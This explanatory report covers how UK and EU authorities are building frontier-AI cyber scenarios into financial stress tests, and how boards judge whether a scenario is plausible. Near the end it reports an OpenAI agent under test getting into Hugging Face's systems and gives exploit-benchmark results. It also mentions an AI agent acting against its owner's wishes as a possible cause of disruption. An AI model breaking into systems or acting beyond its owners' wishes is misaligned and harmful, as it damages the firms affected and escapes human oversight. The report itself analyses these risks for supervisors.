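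By December 2026, the Zero Energy results and the rise in AI-assisted attacks had made the best case hard to defend as a planning assumption. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for November also reported continued progress in open-weight models. The middle scenario still fits the evidence, since AISI's tests have not yet shown whether a model can beat active defenders. Whether events move towards the worst case probably depends a good deal on how fast firms and their suppliers can fix flaws, but the Bank does not specify how fast they would need to be.

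Other combinations are possible. Attackers might get hold of today's models quickly while frontier progress slows, or firms might adapt well while models improve faster than expected. The three scenarios are more useful for tracking which conditions are changing than for listing every possible outcome.

### Outages without an attacker

Firms will have to patch faster and more often in all three scenarios, and the Bank expects this to cause more errors and disruption. Even the best case therefore includes outages that firms or their suppliers cause themselves.

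Researchers who find a serious software flaw often give the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before publishing it. In the past, attackers then usually needed more time to turn the published flaw into a working attack, so firms could test a repair before installing it. The ESRB reports in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that current models can shorten the whole process to well under a day, and that the interval between the first attack and widespread automated attacks shrinks from weeks to hours. A firm may sometimes have no safe choice, because it cannot test and install a repair before attackers are ready to exploit the flaw.

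A firm can patch quickly and risk breaking a critical system, or test the patch carefully first and remain exposed in the meantime. It faces a similar choice once an intruder is inside. If people investigate first, the intruder has more time, but automated defences that react immediately may cut off services customers need. UK authorities asked firms in May to consider automated defences, so outages caused by such defences may also become more common.

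A scenario designer can defend an outage caused by a bad patch more easily than one caused by an AI system, because a bad patch has a clear precedent and requires no guesses about an attacker's intentions. The ESRB cites estimates that the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. That update was a single event, but AI could lead to many hurried updates in the same weeks at firms that depend on one another.

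### The ESRB's three narratives

The ESRB published its analysis alongside a formal warning. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026), the ESRB considers these developments a source of systemic risk and wants operators of important payment and settlement systems to review and update their cybersecurity.

An appendix to the ESRB's analysis contains three hypothetical narratives meant to give people a common understanding of how AI could affect the financial system. They are simplified, do not cover every possibility, and could overlap. The ESRB presents them in order of severity but says they carry no implied likelihood and are not an authoritative ladder of escalation.

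#### Loss of trust in smaller institutions

The attacks begin when organised criminals and state-affiliated hackers who want money gain access to frontier AI. They target firms with weak security and assets that are easy to steal or transfer, mainly small and medium-sized banks, non-bank financial firms and companies that hold crypto-assets.

The attackers are only loosely connected, and each attack stays local. Most banks suffer minor losses, but authorities have to wind down or restructure one of them. Several crypto-asset companies lose large amounts of data, and some go bankrupt. The disruption then spreads through a loss of confidence. Customers of smaller banks move their money to larger ones, and some capital leaves the EU. Rating agencies downgrade smaller institutions, which drives out more money and makes funding more expensive. The financial system keeps running, but smaller institutions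 end up weaker.

#### Espionage

In this narrative, only a few highly capable states have access to the best models. Their intelligence services use these models against large EU banks and financial authorities, including central banks, to gain a long-term advantage. Within three months, they have established themselves inside most of these institutions.

Large banks notice anomalies but generally attribute them to noise in their systems. The ECB and several national central banks detect more sophisticated attacks but remain convinced that nobody has got in. No service stops. Over the following years, foreign competitors use stolen information to win contracts and market share, and trust declines as people worry about their personal data.

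#### Disruption of core infrastructure

A hostile state obtains a fully working frontier model. Intelligence agencies expect the model to leak more widely within months, but wrongly conclude that the state will mostly use it against defence companies and the energy and water sectors. Instead, the state starts to gain access to the EU's payment, clearing and settlement systems, and prepares a disinformation campaign to accompany the attack.

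The state attacks earlier than planned when it can no longer hide that it is using the model and fears a leak. It attacks the core infrastructures, launches the disinformation and passes the model to criminals and activists, who carry out their own attacks. The infrastructures' contingency arrangements cannot cope with so much at once. The narrative ends with severe short-term and long-term damage to the EU financial sector.

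### Using the narratives in a test

Each of the three narratives has a different measure of severity. The harm is lost deposits in the narrative about smaller institutions and lost secrets in the espionage narrative. Only the attack on core infrastructure causes the long loss of service that cyber stress tests usually examine.

The espionage narrative could still help a test designer. A scenario like Denmark's in 2025, in which someone alters data for weeks before anyone notices, requires an intruder who can stay hidden, and the ESRB describes hidden intruders at most large banks. The ESRB also warns that models could help attackers position themselves in critical systems, either to steal data over a long period or to cause coordinated disruption. But the narrative offers no evidence that any of this has happened, so it can only help make a designer's story coherent.

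The attack on core infrastructure is also not the worst version imaginable. The state has to act early, hoping that the access it has already gained will be enough, and could presumably have done more with more time. The ESRB also describes this attacker inconsistently, listing it as a state with second-tier cyber capability and then calling it highly capable. This affects the scenario's plausibility, because many more states belong to the second tier than to the first.

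In all three narratives, EU institutions lack proper access to comparable models for their own defence, which makes each outcome worse. This assumption reflected the export restriction on Anthropic's models in June, although that lasted only weeks. The ESRB argues more generally that the EU cannot count on early access to future models, because most of the companies that make them are based elsewhere.

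The Bank of England assumed better-equipped defenders in its middle scenario, where large firms use frontier AI to find and fix their weaknesses. In July it launched a forum for systemically important firms and infrastructures with access to frontier models, along with the relevant authorities. The two institutions' scenarios differ partly because they assume different defences. A bank that operates in both the UK and the EU would need to decide which assumption to use, since the choice could change how quickly the bank detects an attack in the scenario.

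The ESRB also describes how harm could build up without any one large attack. Financial stability has depended on attacks rarely succeeding or overlapping, and on coordinated attacks being expensive. If AI makes attacks cheap, the financial system has to absorb more of them at once, even if the attackers are unconnected. Most stress tests begin with one event, so they may miss this pressure.

### Calls from international bodies

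Other bodies, including the IMF in its June note, have focused on shared suppliers and simultaneous disruption. Also in June, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI's cyber capabilities were developing over months rather than years.

Andrew Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries. SC Media UK's *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI poses risks to financial infrastructure* reports his concern about the systems that other firms depend on. The FSB has consulted on how financial firms should adopt AI, including the cyber risks.

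The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few suppliers amplify operational risk. It includes a special feature on how AI and cybersecurity affect each other, Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026).

The November record of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee cites recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft that showed how disruption at a single provider can affect many firms. These examples are more useful to a scenario designer than a general warning, even if AI had nothing to do with them, because a real outage has a known length and a list of affected customers.

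International agreement about the direction of the risk doesn't mean that authorities have agreed on a level of severity. They share much of the same evidence, including AISI's tests, so their similar warnings are weaker support than if each had gathered its own. The Bank wants authorities to work towards consistent approaches to testing through the FSB and the G7, partly because weak recovery in one country could hurt firms in another.

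### What the sources specify

| Element of severity | Bank of England | ESRB and other bodies | Figure given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Less time to identify, contain and recover from incidents | Less time to patch. Spies remain unrecognised inside banks | Weeks to hours for patching, and three months for spies to enter most large banks |
| Number of firms hit | Several firms or suppliers at once | Many small firms separately, or core infrastructures together. IMF: many institutions through one flaw | None |
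| Shared suppliers | Main route to wide disruption in the middle scenario | Damage depends on the supplier's market share. ECB: reliance on a small group of suppliers | None |
| Damaged data | Doubts about records if attackers break the cryptography that protects them | Crypto-asset companies lose large volumes of data to theft or deletion | None |
| Duration | Heavy patching may become permanent | Short-term and long-term damage from an attack on core infrastructure | None for an outage |
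| Outages from hurried patching | More likely in all three scenarios | More likely for critical functions | None for future outages |
| Recovery | Suppliers may be unable to help every customer at once | Infrastructures' contingency arrangements fail | None |

Almost all the figures concern the early part of an attack. They could help a firm decide how quickly its staff must patch a system or respond to a warning, but not how many days customers should go without payments in a test. Denmark's 2023 test specified a seven-day outage, in a scenario that did not depend on AI.

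An attack's speed may be a misleading guide to its severity. A faster attack gives a firm less time to prevent damage, but rebuilding a database takes just as long whether a person or an AI system damaged it. AI could prolong a disruption more by hitting many firms at once. In the Bank's worst case, a supplier that normally helps one customer recover in two days may have to make most of its customers wait. A designer can therefore justify a longer outage by the number of firms affected and the capacity of their shared suppliers, instead of just asserting that an AI attack would be worse.

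Surprisingly, neither the Bank's three AI scenarios nor the ESRB's narratives concentrate on corrupted bank records, although the Bank centred its 2022 and 2024 cyber stress tests on damaged data. In November, the Bank's committee raised the related possibility that, if AI helped attackers exploit weaknesses in cryptography, people might doubt whether contracts, transactions and long-standing records were genuine. That could be worse than losing a single database, since firms often use cryptography to prove which copy of a record to trust.

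The Bank's 2024 list of severity amplifiers also included volatile markets. In July 2026 it warned that geopolitical tension raises the risk of cyberattacks, including AI-enabled ones, and that such attacks could coincide with other stresses and make them worse. In November the Financial Policy Committee was worried that several financial vulnerabilities would materialise at once. The published AI scenarios do not specify a market crisis already under way, so a firm that wants to test this combination has to add one.

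### Recovery becomes a larger part of the test

The Bank's view of recovery became firmer between July and November. In July it asked whether the current standard was still adequate, or whether authorities should expect more of the systems behind the most important services. Its two examples of stronger measures were a firm rebuilding its systems from scratch in an isolated environment, or having a stand-in facility that provided a minimum level of service.

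In November the Financial Policy Committee said all firms should have credible back-up and substitute arrangements for the vital services the financial system relies on. The measures it listed, such as back-ups that nobody can alter, resemble those the largest firms were already adopting in 2025. The committee did not limit this expectation to attacks by AI, and it accepted that policy could not eliminate every effect of a disruption.

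The Bank is also working with the industry to identify the minimum activities in payments and financial markets that must continue, or resume quickly, after a severe disruption. It is starting with retail and wholesale payments and the sterling interest-rate markets, particularly the settlement of UK government bonds. The work could eventually give test designers a clearer outcome to avoid. They could then ask what combination of failures would push the system below the minimum, as in a reverse stress test, without first deciding how capable the attacker is.

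On 17 November the Treasury designated five more companies as critical third parties, which are suppliers to the financial sector that UK authorities can oversee directly. From 18 March 2027, regulated firms will also have to report their dependencies on important suppliers in a consistent form. This should help the authorities estimate how many firms a supplier's failure would affect, one of the missing figures. The reports may come too late for the early design of the 2027 test. The committee also acknowledged that the regime for critical third parties would only partly address the risks of frontier AI.

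### From a recommendation to a test

Before the Bank announced an AI-specific stress test, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended that the Bank and the FCA run such tests. But the committee wanted them to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks", which could happen without any cyberattack.

The Bank replied on 1 April 2026. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), by then the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the committee's view that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach but agreed that stress testing and scenario analysis were valuable. Most of the answer described work on how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets. Breeden added that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in various forms of cyber and operational testing.

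Breeden's letter also mentions that the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group's AI taskforce had already published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies, to help firms test and prepare. The scenario library that contains them is dated October 2025, nine months before the Bank wrote that AI might move the bar. Firms that want an AI scenario therefore don't have to wait for the Bank, although scenarios written before the 2026 advances may need revising.

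In July the Bank said its testing would probably need to give more weight to disruption at many firms at once and to failures that spread through technology supply chains. It would also need to consider whether existing tools and coordination arrangements would still be good enough if firms had less time to respond. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering a test of AI's effect on the sector, a wider subject than cyberattacks.

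The plan to include frontier AI in the 2027 test became public in the November *Financial Stability Report*. According to Business Quarter, the test will examine how individual institutions and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services, and how the disruption could affect financial stability. The committee itself recorded only that the Bank is adapting its testing and exercising toolkit to threats enabled by frontier AI.

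The exercise planned for December 2026, on simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI, will test the authorities instead of the firms. An authority that can manage one bank's crisis may find it much harder to manage several, especially if it doesn't know whether they have the same cause. Decisions made for one incident, such as advising firms to disconnect from a supplier, could also make another worse. The exercise could therefore reveal problems that a test of firms would miss, although a short exercise cannot show how long firms would take to recover.

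Firms are unlikely to dismiss AI as irrelevant to them. Business Quarter reports that 88% of firms responding to a survey by the Bank and the FCA expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. Firms that accept the danger is growing may still think a particular scenario is too severe. New guidance will not settle that disagreement soon, because the authorities are consulting until 26 February 2027 on how firms should manage cyber risk, and the proposals only clarify existing requirements.

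### What the authorities have not published

The public descriptions of the 2027 scenario leave open what causes the disruption. It could be an attack run by AI, a rushed repair, the failure of an AI company that many banks use, or an AI agent that acts against its owner's wishes. The Financial Policy Committee discussed all of these dangers in some form during 2026. Each cause would test different things. After an attack, a bank has to find out whether an intruder is still inside, while after a bad repair it can usually start restoring systems once it identifies the fault.

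The Bank has also not published which services the test will cover, how many firms the disruption will hit, how long it will last or whether it will damage data. It has not said whether it will use any of its three July scenarios. The authorities have announced the theme of the December exercise but not the incidents, and it is unclear whether they will publish any lessons from it.

Some of this is normal for the Bank's tests, and the public may not see how severe the AI scenario was until well after the test starts. If it starts in spring, as the 2026 test did, firms will begin before the Bank publishes its cloud disruption findings in the summer, although the Bank's designers should already have seen much of the evidence.

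There is little reason to keep the assumed length of the outage and the number of firms affected secret. These figures would be of little use to an attacker, and other firms could use them to judge whether their own scenarios are too mild.

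## Judging whether a scenario is plausible

Firms taking part in the Bank of England's 2027 test will probably argue about whether its scenario is plausible, and they may have different parts of it in mind. In the Bank's 2022 scenario, an attacker with inside help changed payee details at two firms at once. One director might have doubted that anyone could get that far. Another might have accepted the break-in but doubted that the attacker would reach both firms together, or that the records would take so long to repair. The first doubt hardly matters in a test that starts after the defences have failed, but the other two concern how severe the test is.

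People judging an AI scenario also have to judge the future in which it takes place. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, calls this "plausibility squared", because it takes one judgement about whether a given future will follow from our present and another about what would be plausible in that future. In the worst case that the Bank described in July, capable models spread quickly and firms adapt too slowly, and then disruption spreads through payments and settlement. Someone who doubts that models and firms will develop this way and someone who doubts the resulting disruption will both call the scenario implausible, but evidence about settlement systems will persuade only the person who doubts the disruption.

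Nordmann recommends that people who make claims about an assumed future point out every relevant way it differs from the present, so that others can question the differences. He doubts that foresight methods such as Delphi panels can settle disputes over these claims unless someone first restates them as claims about trends already under way. Some assumptions about AI hold up better than others when restated this way. AISI has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so a designer can defend the assumption that criminals will soon have today's capabilities. Much less measurement supports the assumption that suppliers will be too busy to help all their customers.

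### Likely or credible

Psychologists define plausibility in two ways, according to Wertgen and Richter (2020). One definition is the acceptability or likelihood of a situation, which makes plausibility a rough kind of probability. The other is how well a scenario fits what a person already knows, so even a very rare event could be plausible.

Many scenario planners prefer the second idea. The oil company Shell avoided probabilities in its scenario work in the 1970s and 1980s because assigning them assumes that somebody can list all the possible outcomes, and its planners did not think they could do that for the distant future. The approach taught at Oxford is similar. *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, by Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, advises companies to develop several plausible scenarios rather than try to predict the future.

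Nordmann places plausibility on a scale that runs from what is logically possible to what actually happens. Something logically possible may break the laws of physics, something physically possible may be beyond human ability, and something technically possible may be unfeasible given the money, law and infrastructure of a particular world. A feasible scenario is plausible if people can imagine it without much difficulty, so that "if it actually came about we should not be terribly surprised". Horse-drawn buses are feasible, since cities once used them, but a plan to bring them back today would not be plausible. Probability comes next on the scale, and people estimate how likely a scenario is only after deciding to take it seriously.

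This order suits the UK rules, under which the Prudential Regulation Authority wants firms to rule out implausible events without spending much time on the relative probability of the rest. Nordmann also explains why a huge potential harm does not make up for a scenario's implausibility. Risk analysts often multiply probability by impact, so a tiny chance of an enormous loss can count for a lot. But he notes that nobody has to take seriously the idea that a physics experiment will create a black hole and destroy the Earth, however bad that would be.

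The ladder is also useful for checking arguments based on AI tests. AISI's results on simulated networks show that certain attacks are technically possible, but a scenario in which payments stop also needs someone with the motive, access and patience to stop them. Nordmann criticises the attitude that whatever can be done will be done, because it skips the steps in between.

Plausibility and probability are hard to keep apart in practice. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, surveyed the history of both words and argued that planners should stop choosing between them, since combining them makes more methods available. For example, a designer could screen out scenarios that don't fit existing knowledge, then ask experts roughly how likely the remaining ones are. In risk analysis, Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), in *The concept of plausibility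 in a risk analysis context*, found that most definitions treat plausibility as an expression of uncertainty. They concluded that it combines likelihood with a judgement about the knowledge behind it.

That last idea seems the most useful for AI scenarios. An expert might give both a long power cut and an AI attack on a payment system a one in a hundred chance. If the first estimate came from decades of outages and the second from one afternoon's discussion, a board should treat them differently, but it couldn't see the difference from the probabilities alone.

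### Criteria for judging a scenario

Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, consider a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to call it "occurrable". They developed a set of indications for judging this and tested them on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. They also distinguish plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability. These distinctions are useful because a scenario can be consistent but have no evidence behind it, and a board that calls a scenario implausible may mean that it is unwelcome.

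Wiek and colleagues were interested in the evidence for a scenario. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!*, asked instead why people believe one. Drawing on philosophy, psychology, narrative theory and linguistics, she linked their judgements to three things:

- the scenario's storytelling and internal structure;
- how credible people find its sources and methods;
- people's own worldviews and styles of thinking.

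Schmidt-Scheele's model concerns people who had no part in writing the scenario, as is the case for most boards. The third factor does not depend on the evidence, so two boards could reach opposite conclusions about the same scenario without either getting the facts wrong. She adds that plausibility is necessary for people to use a scenario but does not guarantee that they will.

*Understanding "plausibility"* (Urueña, 2019) finds no consensus on what the word means and distinguishes two roles for it. Plausibility can limit which scenarios people consider, or it can help them imagine futures they would otherwise have missed. Financial rules use it mainly as a limit. Near-miss analysis, in which designers ask how a past incident could have gone worse, is closer to the second role.

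Readers may also take "plausible" to mean "probable", whatever the designer intended. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this with 264 graduates recruited online. The participants studied diagrams of the forces that affect COVID-19 deaths and house prices, saw the current figures, and then gave a high and a low value for a date in 2022. A third of the conditions used the word "probable", a third "plausible" and a third "surprising".

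| Word in the question | Average gap between high and low house price estimates |
|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000–£85,000 |
| Plausible | £83,000–£100,000 |
| Surprising | £174,000–£213,000 |

Each range in the table covers a simple and a complicated version of the diagram. "Surprising" produced clearly wider estimates on both subjects. "Plausible" and "probable" did not differ significantly for deaths, and the difference for house prices was only just significant. Derbyshire and colleagues therefore suggest asking scenario writers for surprising outcomes.

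The participants were not experts and were estimating familiar quantities, so the results of this experiment may not apply to a bank's risk committee. But they suggest that a firm that asks its staff for a "severe but plausible" outage may get something close to the worst they think likely. As an easy precaution, the firm could also ask for an outage that would surprise them.

### Detail makes a story convincing

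Scenario writers add detail to make a story believable. The difficulty is that a more detailed story is usually less likely to come true. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens.

In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed how readily people break this rule. In their best-known experiment, they described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who was outspoken and bright and had been concerned about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable than the first, but 85% of the students chose it, presumably because it sounded more like Linda.

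A second experiment is closer to stress testing. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the first group and 0.47% for the second. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high because the invasion gave participants a reason for the suspension.

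Each uncertain step added to an attack story makes the whole story less likely. Suppose a story has four steps, each with an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous one has. The whole story then has a 41% chance, and a fifth step with the same chance of success lowers that to 33%. But the fifth step may also fill a gap in the explanation and make the story feel more likely to a reader. Stories about AI are probably especially prone to this, because the designer can describe what a model does at each stage in convincing technical language.

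Other psychologists doubted that these results were all errors. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The "conjunction fallacy" revisited*, argued that many people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible" or "believable", and on that reading Linda's second description may well be the better answer. This is a fair objection to the Linda experiment, but it is less convincing for the forecasters, who gave numerical probabilities and each saw only one version, so nothing prompted them to compare the two.

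Tversky and Kahneman also found a partial remedy. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the combination than for heart attacks alone. When they asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. Organisers of an expert panel could likewise ask in how many of 100 such attacks the intruder would reach the back-ups.

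A scenario designer can reply that the story represents a class of events and was never meant as a forecast. The Bank of England's story, in which an attacker strikes two firms with an insider's help outside business hours, stood for all events in which payment data become unreliable. That class is far more likely than any one scenario within it, and it includes scenarios nobody has imagined. Kaplan and Garrick, in a 1981 paper that Derbyshire and colleagues cite, wanted risk assessments to have a category for scenarios that the assessors had not thought of.

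A detailed scenario can be judged by the probability of the broader class of events it represents if the lessons of the test would hold across that class. If a bank learns that it cannot rebuild a database in less than four days, that lesson applies to almost any cause of damage. But if the bank fails only because the attack falls on the last day of the quarter, during a market panic and while its main supplier is down, the result applies to a much smaller class, and the designer can no longer use the probability of the larger one. Designers could avoid confusing the two classes by stating which details matter to the result and which only make the exercise playable.

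### Dismissing what has not happened

The opposite mistake is to treat an event as impossible because there is no example of it. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, described how banks had done this in his February 2009 speech *Why banks failed the stress test*. He blamed "disaster myopia", the economists Guttentag and Herring's term for people's tendency to underestimate the probability of bad outcomes, especially ones they last saw long ago. Banks had estimated their risks from the decade before the crisis, which was unusually stable in Britain, so a return to ordinary historical volatility was an extraordinary event by their models' estimates.

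In *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012), Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed the stress tests that authorities had run on whole banking systems. The scenarios used before the financial crisis had been too mild, but the economists thought harsher ones might also have produced reassuring results, because the models did not properly capture how stress feeds on itself. They concluded that such tests are poor at giving early warning in calm times and can lull policymakers into a false sense of security, but are useful for managing a crisis once it has started.

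The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, thinks the lesson is fading. In July 2026 he told MPs that memories of the crisis were disappearing "into rear-view mirrors" and that people now said the response had been too strong, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The problem is worse for cyber risk, because there has been no system-wide cyber crisis to remember.

A precedent is also a weaker guide than it seems, because conditions may have changed since. Nordmann gives the example of a debate over whether to release an offender after 15 years of prison and treatment. What the man did before is evidence of what he might do next, but the treatment may have made it less reliable. Similarly, if AI lets attackers coordinate without many skilled people, decades in which attacks on banks rarely coincided are weaker evidence that future attacks will rarely coincide. Change can also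 make a past event less likely to recur, as when a bank has rebuilt its back-up systems since its last bad outage.

Not every unprecedented event is plausible. Neither a systemic cyberattack nor the black hole scenario has ever happened, so the lack of precedent doesn't distinguish them. But the experience before 2008 shows that the absence of a recent example should not settle the matter by itself. A risk committee should ask what has kept the event from happening and whether that still holds.

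People can overestimate the likelihood of familiar scenarios and underestimate that of unfamiliar ones. Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1973 that people judge likelihood partly by how easily scenarios come to mind. AI attacks come to mind very easily after a year of headlines, so a board in late 2026 may be as likely to overestimate them as a board in 2006 was to underestimate a collapse in mortgage lending.

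### The dispute over AI

Few people now deny that frontier AI affects cyber risk. Crisanto and colleagues say the debate is about how quickly and extensively it does so.

Some people regard the newest models as a systemic threat. They point out that a model can scan huge amounts of code quickly, which lets attackers operate on a much larger scale. In a speech in Venice in June 2026, ECB president Christine Lagarde compared controlling AI to preventing the spread of weapons (The Next Web, 2026), and warned that AI was creating new concentrations of risk in finance. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that frontier AI had unambiguously increased the risk of financial instability, and that the companies developing the models had been surprised by how fast the models improved.

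Others think AI mainly speeds up old methods, which basic security and banks' existing risk management can handle. If they are right, existing scenarios may also be enough. The ECB's 2024 test assumed that every preventive measure had failed, so banks had to recover whether or not an AI system was responsible. The Next Web describes the test of 109 banks as an "AI-powered" attack scenario, but the scenario in the ECB's published outline did not depend on AI.

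ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real software, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 15 of the tasks, GPT-5.5 in 120 and Claude Mythos Preview in 157. People worried about systemic risk can point to the roughly tenfold increase between the two Claude models, while sceptics can point out that Mythos Preview still failed at more than four tasks out of five. The increase seems more important for a stress test, because the scenario has to remain credible for a year or two and later models have already done far better on other tests.

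The July incident, in which an OpenAI agent under test got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, is similarly ambiguous, because one side can cite the attack and the other the response. Crisanto and colleagues treat it as preliminary evidence that abilities shown in tests carry over to real systems, but OpenAI had relaxed the usual safeguards and supplied a lot of computing power. Hugging Face found that the agent had reached only limited internal data, and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours rather than days.

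Much of the disagreement arises because the sceptics are thinking of a break-in at a single firm, while the other side is thinking of many firms failing together. A bank could therefore accept the sceptical view for its own tests, but a supervisor testing the whole system should be slower to do so. The ECB's 2024 scenario treated each bank as the only victim, so it does not cover many firms failing together.

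Both sides expect models to find more flaws and poorly protected firms to suffer more break-ins, so evidence of either would change neither side's view. The sceptics should change their minds if a model stayed hidden in a network with active defenders long enough to do serious damage, or if attackers used one newly found flaw to disrupt several well-run banks before anyone could fix it. Those who see a systemic threat should worry less if defenders at large banks repeatedly caught AI-run attacks in authorised tests, and if firms' repair times fell faster than attackers' preparation times. A long period in which attacks multiplied without shared suppliers failing would also support the sceptics, provided criminals had capable models throughout.

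AISI's planned tests with active defences could help in judging whether a scenario is plausible, but neither they nor a bank's own penetration tests can show whether anyone would want to halt a country's payments.

### Who decides, and what they want

Because the evidence leaves so much to judgement, the interests of the people judging it matter. In the same 2009 speech, Haldane said that before the crisis the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, had asked banks why the stresses in their own tests were so modest. One participant explained that nobody had any incentive to show management a severe stress, because if a shock that bad occurred, staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to save the bank anyway.

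Firms still have reasons to prefer mild scenarios. Stephen Blyth, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee who used to trade in the markets it oversees, acknowledged a similar interest at the July hearing. MPs asked him about former colleagues who had warned that a proposed limit on borrowing against government bonds would backfire. He called their warning "a very effective lobbying argument" and said he would have made it too in their position. But a self-interested argument can still be correct, and a bank that calls a scenario unrealistic may know something about its own systems that the supervisor doesn't.

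Security vendors and AI companies have the opposite interest. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against cyberattacks, expects researchers to find more software flaws in six months than in the previous 30 years. It also produced the 29-minute figure for how fast intruders spread. Crisanto and colleagues cite a count for 2026 that reportedly found Anthropic using the word "risk" 336 times and OpenAI 30 times. Critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to promote its products.

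Counting how often a company uses the word "risk" can't show whether its warnings are sincere, because a company that believed it had built something dangerous would use the word a lot too. Anthropic also held back Claude Mythos Preview from general sale, which is an expensive way to advertise. The more practical problem is that outsiders can't check much of the underlying evidence. Anthropic reported that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. That is a good reason not to publish them, but it means a board has to take the company's word for what they were. Tests by public bodies such as AISI therefore carry more weight in an argument about plausibility, even when a company's own figures support the same conclusion.

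Supervisors have interests as well. They have a reason to be severe because they will take much of the blame if the system fails in a way they never tested. They also face pressure to avoid burdening banks, and MPs pressed Bailey on whether regulation was holding back growth. Because "severe but plausible" has no fixed measure, a supervisor can yield to either pressure without breaking any rule.

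### Publishing scenarios in advance

The United States has had the most open argument about this discretion. The Federal Reserve's annual stress test helps determine how much capital large banks must hold, so a harsher scenario can cost them billions of dollars. In December 2024, banking and business groups sued the Fed, partly because it had not let the public comment on the scenarios and models. The Fed had announced the day before that it would seek changes to the test.

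In October 2025 the Fed asked for public comment on its models, its framework for designing scenarios and the draft scenarios for 2026. It adopted final scenarios in February 2026. It also decided to leave banks' existing stress-related capital requirements in place until 2027, so that it could consider the comments on its models before calculating new requirements.

Supporters think that a public authority should explain rules that impose such large costs, and that outsiders may catch mistakes. Comments can also come from people with no reason to want a mild test. Blyth told the Treasury Committee that when the Bank of England consulted on bank capital, banks naturally preferred lower requirements, but academics and bank analysts argued for higher ones.

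Michael Barr, a Fed governor and former vice chair for supervision, voted against the October proposals. He and other critics fear that banks will adjust their portfolios to do well in the published scenario without becoming safer, and that a long consultation will make it harder to change the test when new risks appear. The Fed proposed to limit the first problem by basing the test on banks' balance sheets at the end of September, before it published the draft scenarios.

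An earlier American test supports the second fear. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies. Their regulator set out the test in a published rule, then left the model unchanged while mortgage lending changed. The house price scenario was also too mild. The test gave no useful warning before the government took over both companies in 2008. Publication alone did not cause this failure, but slow revision would be a serious handicap in a test of AI-enabled attacks.

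Leitner and Williams show mathematically in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023) that keeping a stress test model secret from banks deters them from gaming the test, but can also discourage socially useful investments because banks can't tell how the regulator will treat them. Which effect is larger depends on the circumstances, including how much the regulator knows about the banks.

The objection to advance notice is weaker for cyber stress tests, at least as authorities run them now. No capital requirement depends directly on the result, so a bank has less to gain by gaming the test. If a bank improves its back-ups after reading the scenario, that is an outcome the supervisor wants. A bank could still rehearse one recovery plan so well that it looked more resilient than it was. That is a reason to publish the general severity and hold back some of the events.

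The Fed also limits its own discretion in a way that cyber supervisors have not yet copied. Under a policy dating from 2013, the unemployment rate in its severe scenario generally rises by three to five percentage points, or by more if needed to reach at least 10%. The rise is therefore larger when unemployment is already low. This counteracts disaster myopia, because the test gets harsher in good times, when people are least inclined to imagine a crisis. A comparable rule for cyber tests would need an agreed measure of disruption, and the authorities have not published one.

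### Published safeguards

Recording the reasons for accepting or rejecting a scenario is the simplest protection against both kinds of error. The Basel Committee already wants banks to document their choice of scenarios, and Nordmann's advice to list the assumptions would make that record more useful. If a firm records that it rejected an AI scenario because no model has beaten active defenders, its successors will know to reopen the question when one does. They would not know this if the firm had written only that the scenario was "not considered plausible". Glette-Iversen and colleagues' definition suggests recording the strength of the evidence too, separately from any estimate of likelihood.

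Outside reviewers help most when their interests differ from those of the scenario's author. The Basel Committee's principles call for challenge and regular review of stress-testing frameworks, and supervisors can compare one firm's scenarios with its peers'. The Danish firms that helped write their own scenario could spot technical mistakes, but somebody without a stake in the result would have been better placed to judge whether it was harsh enough.

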